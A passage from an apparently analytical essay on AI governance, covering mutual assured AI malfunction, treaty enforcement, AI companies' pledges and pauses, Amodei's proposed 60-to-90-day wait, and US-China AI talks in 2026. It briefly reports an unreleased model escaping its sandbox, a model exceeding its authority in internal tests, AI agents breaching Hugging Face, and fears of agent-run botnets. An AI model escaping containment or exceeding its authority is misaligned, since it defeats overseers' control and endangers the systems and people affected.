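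*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could make its restraint believable. One speculative idea is a mechanism that would automatically degrade American assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, if credible evidence showed that the country had broken its word. The United States could evade this by training new AI systems without the mechanism, so the discovery of such systems would also have to trigger it. The paper suggests that simple constraints are harder to fool than complicated ones, since a device can check its location more easily than it can recognise a first strike. For the same reason, a chip that is physically bad at training is more reassuring than a promise not to train on it.

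### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States that can't make binding commitments might still deter each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence system they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. If every major power expects this, none has much reason to start.

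The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expect governments to be tempted to interfere with one another's projects anyway, and argue that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also describes threats of this kind as a possible default, but their stability as very uncertain.

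MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for such a threat to work. There must be a *red line*, an agreed trigger for the response, that a state has to cross to build the forbidden system. Rivals must have made clear beforehand where the line is, and must be able to see a state cross it. They need the ability and the will to carry out the threat. The harm they threaten must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state's leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

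It is hard to threaten enough harm to deter a state when the prize is so valuable. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 200 to a state and the project costs 50. The state will go ahead unless it expects its rivals to stop it at least 75% of the time. With a prize of 1,000, they would have to stop it 95% of the time. MIRI doubts that interference could do more than delay a project. In war games described in its essay, American and Chinese players often interfered with each other's programmes, and both sides continued more slowly, though MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small. Threatening a country's other assets as well would add to the harm, but it would also make a wider war more likely.

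#### Ambiguous triggers

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a project to take months and be visible to rivals. MIRI replies that others expect it to go much faster, and that a red line so close to superintelligence leaves almost no room for error. A state could also approach the line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. AI's growing role in Anthropic's research may be an example of this.

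An earlier line is possible, but it could forbid a lot of harmless work. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines for automated research. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it should prevent. Another feared that lines drawn too early would hold back beneficial development.

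#### Detection

Governments would also have to recognise a dangerous project from abroad. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) distinguishes two mistakes. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack because it thought they were for superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but watching them doesn't reveal better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them.

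More spying would help only up to a point. A spy who learns enough to judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, and the target can't be sure which the spy was sent to do. States could rely on inspections instead, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat itself would persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state must make a credible threat to get inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

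#### Retaliation

Nuclear deterrence depends on the certainty that the victim of a first strike can strike back. Tan shows how much this matters in a simple model. A first strike pays only if its prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D the loss from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of striking. With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike with a 90% chance of success pays for any prize above about 122. If the chance is only 10%, the prize must exceed 9,100.

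In Tan's model, the loser of an AGI race has no such second strike. MAIM avoids this problem by having rivals act before anyone wins, but it then depends on timing. AI Frontiers describes how each side could come to expect the other to attack once it believes superintelligence is near, which gives both a reason to attack first.

The state whose project is disabled also keeps its other weapons and may use them. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, emphasises that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a nuclear attack. A laboratory's progress is a much less clear trigger, and a government that disabled a foreign data centre might struggle to convince even its allies that it acted in self-defence. Better protection for AI projects could increase the risk of escalation. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if the projects could withstand everything short of missiles,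 deterrence would depend on missiles alone.

MAIM is therefore more plausible as a description of how frightened governments might behave than as a plan for keeping them safe. Its weaknesses are smaller under an agreement, where states have already accepted inspections and a common definition of a violation.

### Graduated enforcement

The draft by Scher and colleagues and the one published with the book have very similar enforcement procedures, which begin with a complaint. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the other side, an executive council can order a *challenge inspection* of the suspected site, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. The council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending what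 both drafts call *protective actions*.

Protective actions include the use of force to stop the development of superintelligence. The drafts treat them as a last resort, to be taken only on credible evidence and in proportion to the threat. A state that takes them must publicly state its purpose and what would make it stop, and may not use them to gain territory or change a government. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. Scher and colleagues state the threat of force openly, though many treaties leave such threats implicit, because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when everyone understands it.

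The two drafts differ most in who can order an inspection. Scher and colleagues give the decision to a council, initially made up of the United States and China, that must reach consensus. Each country could therefore veto inspections of its own sites. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft gives the decision to a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, which decides by simple majority. An accused power could be outvoted on that council, although it would still have a say in choosing the inspectors.

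The consensus rule is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it could make escalation more likely. Both drafts let a member take protective action first and have the council review it afterwards. If China vetoed an inspection that the United States considered urgent, the United States would have only its own intelligence to go on, and its next options would be sanctions or force. The majority rule would give it another way to check its suspicion. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by stationing inspectors permanently at declared data centres, so the veto would matter most for hidden ones.

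The promise not to retaliate is the least believable part of either draft. A small country that had secretly gathered chips might have to accept losing them. But a nuclear power that believed itself innocent would be much less likely to keep the promise, and its rivals would know this before they acted.

A member could also leave openly. Both drafts require a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. After that it would still be subject to protective action if it pursued superintelligence. Finke recommends only four months' notice, based on the shortest time in which a data centre has been built so far. He worries that a country outside the agreement could obtain the chips for a frontier run and start to build, and he wants members to be free to resume before it overtakes them. But a member that left after four months and kept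 its chips could begin a forbidden run the next day, so short notice is reasonable only if the members fear outsiders more than one another.

MIRI describes how one state's departure could end the whole agreement. If a state thought it could reach superintelligence before anyone stopped it, it might try. Other states that still had chips, and weren't sure they could stop the first, might then join the race. The chips that members keep for chatbots would make this possible.

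### Do permitted systems make the threats less credible?

A forbidden cluster is harder to identify among legitimate ones, which makes the threat of force less credible to a cheater. Suppose a country has 100 large clusters, one of which is secretly training a forbidden model, and foreign intelligence agencies flag 90% of illicit clusters but also 5% of innocent ones. The agencies would flag about five innocent clusters, so any flagged cluster would have only about a 15% chance of being the illicit one. Few governments would risk a war on those odds.

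Force would also do more harm if the target served ordinary customers. A data centre that secretly trains a model at night may run a hospital's software during the day. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable use, partly to protect data centres that only serve consumers. AI Frontiers doubts that the United States or China could make this distinction accurately and in time.

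Milder threats may become more credible when people keep lesser systems, because members of the agreement have valuable services to lose. MIRI also suggests banning imports of AI services from countries that stay outside. Governments are much more likely to carry out threats like these than to attack a data centre, and they can reverse the measures if they turn out to be wrong.

Negotiators can also reduce the ambiguity by choosing a red line that doesn't depend on what a model can do. MIRI recommends drawing it earlier, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, and accepts that this would delay some benefits. The draft agreement partly does this, since any undeclared cluster above its size limit is a violation whatever it runs. A chatbot company in a declared building would not be mistaken for a hidden project. Inspectors would still have to tell training from inference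 there, but they could do so on site.

Scher and colleagues could have avoided most of these difficulties by proposing to dismantle the chips. They accept a shorter breakout time because they want to preserve the safe use of existing models and think an agreement that gives up less is more politically feasible. They are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce the rules, would stop a state from building superintelligence even with the chips still in place. But they concede that they may not have found the best balance and that the technical situation could get worse if governments wait.

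Their choice is reasonable as long as a forbidden run takes months and inspectors can see the chips. If inspectors noticed such a run within days, the complaint and inspection would take about another week, leaving most of the four to six months for sanctions and negotiation. Once larger fleets and better algorithms had cut the run to a few weeks, sanctions would hardly have time to work, and governments might have to choose between using force and letting the run finish.

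## How AI companies bargain over slowing down

An AI company can slow down at any time, but only governments can send inspectors into a rival's data centre. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for short periods, and the heads of several companies said they would do more if their rivals joined them.

### The offer to slow if others do

According to the legal publication Lawfare, one market-leading developer has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". Anthropic had made a pledge of this kind by June 2026.

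Such an offer makes sense in a trust dilemma, where each company would rather stop than race as long as the others stop too. But a company that wants to race can safely make the same offer if it expects at least one rival to refuse. If five rivals decide independently and each is 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do is only about a third. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* therefore calls Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

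The offer is more credible if the company says who else would have to hold back before it slows down, and how anyone could check. It is more credible still if the company has already slowed down at its own expense.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) adds that they want to be able to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

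Like Carlsmith, the signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People whose employers were still training stronger models could therefore sign without contradicting themselves. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the main criticisms, including naivety about China and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That last complaint is fair to Amodei, who can tell Anthropic to slow down, but less fair to an engineer at Google or Meta, who can only resign.

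### What the written policies promise

The companies' safety policies also make restraint depend on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

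Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards were not adequate for its models. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

Both policies reverse the conditional offer by letting a company do less on safety when its rivals do less. Under OpenAI's clause, the most careless developer can lower the standards of the others, though not to its own level. Anthropic's revision requires the least of the company when the race is close. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this is also when a leading team gives up the most safety to stay ahead.

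Both changes have a reasonable defence. A company might break a promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do if it came under pressure, and a company that kept the promise might lose the lead to someone less careful. But other companies now have less reason to expect restraint from OpenAI or Anthropic in a close race. The two companies' actions are probably better evidence of their intentions than their promises.

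### What they stopped and what they kept selling

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI paused again in September and later shelved a model it had planned to release in October. According to the Wall Street Journal, that model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its training in August and then delayed its next large training run.

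| Month in 2026 | What the company stopped | What it kept or released |
|---|---|---|
| August (OpenAI) | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Existing GPT models; GPT-6 Astra followed in early September |
| August (Anthropic) | Riskier training environments, for several weeks; outside tests of hacking ability | Existing Claude models; Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September |
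| September (OpenAI) | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | GPT-6 Astra |
| October (OpenAI) | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| November (Anthropic) | Pretraining of its next model, until January 2027 at the earliest; general release of new frontier models | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it had released on 9 November |

Anthropic delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights better and improve its behaviour. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. During the delay, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期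 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continues.

Outsiders cannot verify how long Anthropic's delay was, because they did not see the original start date and will not see pretraining begin. But there is some reason to believe the company. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

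A six-week delay is also a real sacrifice if Amodei's description of the race is accurate. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. The February policy still provides for a pause by a clear leader, but a company with so small a lead hardly fits that description, so Anthropic probably did more than the policy called for.

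How much OpenAI lost by pausing in September is harder to judge. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, refers to the pause's "real competitive cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that customers were using Astra so heavily that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If OpenAI could use some of the idle training chips to serve customers, that would have offset part of the loss.

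In every case the company stopped work on models it did not yet understand well and kept selling those it had already released. Both companies therefore acted as if danger begins somewhere above the capability of their current products. Their internal models fall between the released models and the halted ones, and the delays did not remove them. Anthropic's researchers, for example, can still use the unreleased Model 4 to prepare for the next pretraining run while that run is postponed.

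### Why Amodei wants pacing and rejects a halt

Amodei published his case in two essays, on 12 September and 30 November. In the first, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers could use the time well with current models.

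He now thinks the pace must fall because AI is doing a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. The objection is fair, though a company might reasonably slow down for a much smaller danger.

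Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, nevertheless opposes stopping or pausing AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The worry about authoritarian states applies to a halt that leaves China out. It would be much weaker if inspectors could verify a halt in both the United States and China. The loss of AI's benefits is a weaker objection to a short halt that exempts medical models. The case against a halt therefore depends mostly on the belief that safe development is possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Amodei explains neither this belief nor his confidence that he would notice if it were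 wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party.

If Amodei would welcome a halt that bound everyone, better inspection could persuade him to accept one. If he would refuse even then, better inspection would not change his position, and the other negotiators would have to offer him a cap or a slower pace.

Amodei's own plan starts with inspection. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised this without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI followed. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank, while evaluators whom a company invites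 have no such power. Mowshowitz adds that the access has fallen short of the promise because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points to a conflict of interest, since Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

In the November essay, Amodei asks for laws that would provide some of the missing enforcement. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it. The government or licensed testers would examine the models, and an agency could block the training or release of any model that failed safety standards, which would be stricter for more capable models. The law would also require embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI could conduct AI research.

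### The 60- to 90-day wait

Amodei thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, would be dangerous for any company to attempt. Today's models cannot do it, but he expects they may be able to soon. He would therefore make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, so that people have time to study the new model. A qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

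Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. For two weeks after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. When Amodei announced the rule, two weeks had already passed since Anthropic finished training Model 4.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. He had compared the September essay to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50, and now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumes, for the sake of argument and in his view optimistically, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude would need six more generations to reach a critical level.

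His assumption makes it possible to estimate how much time the waits would buy. Suppose that each new model makes research *k* times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait of *w* days the company can still use the predecessor, which does as much work as the new model would have done in w ÷ k days. Each generation therefore arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/k) days

If each model doubles the speed of research, a company that waits to use its next model loses research time equal to half the wait, or nearly all of it if the previous model contributes very little by comparison.

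| Wait | Delay over six generations if each model doubles the speed | Delay if the predecessor's work hardly counts | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 months | 12 months | 6 |
| 90 days | 9 months | 18 months | 4 |

By this estimate, a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days might gain six to eighteen months. The upper end would give Amodei roughly the extra year or two he hopes to spend on safety. Anthropic's voluntary rule would gain at most three months.

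The last column shows where a wait would matter most. If each generation needs help from the one before, the wait limits how many generations there can be in a year, however fast the research becomes. Without that limit, a runaway might pass through several generations in a few weeks.

But the wait still allows the dangerous step, because the model may start building its successor on day 91. The wait limits how often such steps happen but not how large they are, so a company might respond by making each generation a bigger advance. It could also make a series of small improvements, none of which produced a model that counted as much more capable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Casar renewed his call for a ban in response to the essay.

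The exemption for safety research is another weakness, because the company decides what counts as safety research. Research meant to make models follow instructions has also made them more useful, so a model that helps with such research may still improve its successor.

Amodei would presumably answer that the agency could extend the wait or block the next training run if studying a new model revealed a problem. His proposal therefore depends on whether the tests can detect danger within 90 days, even when a model may recognise that it is being tested. A near-danger party has good reason to doubt that they can. A far-danger party might accept the wait, but it would need to know who could extend it and on what evidence.

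### What his rivals would accept

At a staff meeting shortly before Amodei's first essay, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. He then supported the essay. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, he and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argued that people could lose control of even an AI with perfectly human values if they no longer understood it, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future.

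The limit Altman and Brockman propose would rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. This makes it a cap with a relaxation condition. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. However, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first threshold lies. If it is far above GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could accept it without changing its plans.

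They would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a limit in FLOP does not capture. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers perplexity hard to compare between companies. It also leaves out gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures.

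According to the same article, the main difference between the two proposals is that Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on standards, while Amodei wants a law. Altman and Brockman name neither a verifier nor a penalty. The proposals could still be compatible, since Amodei has welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability.

According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI each endorsed a variation of Amodei's September proposal within hours. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Hassabis may still have been sincere, because he supported a coordinated slowdown and none had begun. But if Anthropic waits for Google and Google waits for an agreement, their conditional offers won't slow either company down.

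Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, and presented this as a decision a company can make for itself. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Schmidt before he joined the company. Their plan, MAIM, relies on threats between states rather than promises between companies. If Meta stays out of a voluntary agreement, the other companies must either tolerate a competitor that can catch up or ask the government to impose limits on Meta.

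### Competition law

Even companies that want to slow down together may be afraid to discuss it. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperating is clearly beneficial. Shared testing and exchanges of safety information raise the same problem to a lesser degree.

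In his September plan, Amodei requests a government waiver that would let competitors discuss limits on the pace of development. Congress could also protect safety cooperation explicitly, perhaps by copying the exemption that already covers companies sharing information about cyberattacks, as another Lawfare article explains. The competition authorities could announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the *rule of reason*, under which the benefits of an agreement count in its favour, instead of treating it as illegal in itself.

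In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A broad exemption would be risky, since companies allowed to discuss when to release their models could also discuss what to charge for them. A narrow one could cover only discussions of training schedules and safety tests, with officials present.

Competition law explains why companies hesitate to slow down together, but it doesn't prevent any of them from slowing down alone, as Anthropic's delay shows. It also matters less if a statute sets the limit, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. A statute could impose Amodei's 90-day wait without any waiver of competition law.

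### Investors and the leader's advantage

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Reuters attributes the gap between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends to investor pressure.

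The shares rose on the day of the second essay, at one point by about 10%. This may mean investors did not see six weeks as a serious loss, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. Investors would probably object more to a halt, which would end the growth they had paid for.

Critics on both left and right suspect that Amodei's proposals protect his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Il Foglio compares him to both groups in the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "Bootleggers and Baptists". The Baptists supported a ban on alcohol sales on moral grounds, and the bootleggers supported it because it removed their legal competitors. A law requiring what Anthropic already does adds little to its costs but raises those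 of other companies.

Rules on frontier AI need not do much harm to small companies. Under a framework that Anthropic published in June, the strictest duties would fall only on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Large companies slightly behind the leaders, such as Meta and xAI, have more to fear.

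How much the leader gains also depends on the kind of limit. A halt would preserve its lead while it lasted, but a wait that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, would hold the leader back while its followers caught up. If Amodei cared only about Anthropic's lead, he should prefer a halt, which he rejects. But a halt would also deprive Anthropic of future models to sell, so pacing may still suit the company best.

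A related suspicion is that companies call whatever they already sell safe. Some evidence contradicts this. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it could have sold it, and Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But none of the pauses took a product off the market. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks earlier in the year, though Fortune attributes this to export controls, not a change of mind at Anthropic.

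In its latest pause, Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it becomes better at detecting misuse, but it still sells Fable 5.2, which also depends on detecting misuse. The newer models may be dangerous enough to justify the difference. Other parties to a negotiation would want an outside tester to confirm that by applying the same standard to the models a company sells and the ones it holds back.

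## What governments have asked for and refused

An American law of the kind Amodei proposes would not bind laboratories in China, so a worldwide limit on frontier systems needs the consent of both governments. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions, but they did not agree to limit which models are built.

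### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. Xi seemed to want an emergency channel between the two capitals, and a large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 with high hopes. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The Chinese delegates soon turned to export controls on chips, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

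This is Sullivan's account, and Chinese officials might describe the talks differently. But their suspicion is easy to understand, because Washington wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI while refusing to sell China the best chips for building it.

In November 2024 the two sides did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Officials then resumed discussing an emergency channel.

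During Xi's visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Both are in the seventh item of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), which lists the results of the visit. Nothing on the list limits the development of AI. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel.

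Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Such a channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not prevent either country from training such an agent.

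In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what Washington wanted next. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. He also warned against illusions about their differences. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that after the September summit he had mentioned harder subjects for later talks, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

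Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

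| Subject | Date | Status | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Agreed by both sides | One military use |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | September 2026 | In both governments' written accounts | Nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | In both governments' written accounts | Nothing |
| Exchange of testing practices | November 2026 | Expected by Bessent before the Shenzhen meeting | Nothing |
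| Humans in major military decisions | November 2026 | Announced by Bessent, but in no written statement | Some military uses |

The two restrictions in the table apply to the use of AI, so either country could observe both and still train the strongest model it can. They are also easy to comply with, because a government that wants faster weapons can keep an officer in the chain of command, and nobody has to inspect a data centre. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

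The two governments have no shared terms for defining a limit. The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI", and a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the phrase used by the American side, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*. Under the American usage, a treaty banning superintelligence would ban every chatbot, so negotiators who wanted to keep lesser systems would have to define the forbidden ones by computing power or capability.

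### What American policy implies

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. He evidently meant to leave the rules unchanged, although his words taken literally propose a halt to the technology. That same week he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

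Trump gives the American lead as his main reason. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the summit he said the country would not be "putting on brakes", was at least a year ahead of China, and would not share its technology. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he then announced "joint guardrails" with China and said both countries wanted moderate safety rules that did not "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These statements are consistent if he accepts inexpensive rules that each country applies to itself. A halt would not meet either condition, because it would deprive investors of the stronger models they have paid for and would make sense to him only if China stopped too.

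American companies face few federal demands. In June Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Each company promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not cap what the companies may train. An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own safety policy, but the company would decide how to respond.

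Washington is much stricter with China. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the H200, a second-tier product that requires a licence. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules again, including those for chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chip controls in effect cap one country's training compute. Unlike the caps proposed by Aguirre or Scher and colleagues, this one has no agreed ceiling, and China has no say in when it ends.

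Bessent calls Chinese models dangerous and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He therefore seems to judge safety by who owns a system as much as by what it can do. None of the three kinds of party described earlier reasons this way, because each believes either that AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability or that it never does. A government has little reason to accept a limit that binds it and its rival equally if it thinks its own superintelligence would be safe and its rival's would not.

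Trump himself mostly talks like a sceptic. In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that need watching. His officials have been more cautious. They sought an emergency channel after Mythos appeared and want to discuss uncontrollable agents.

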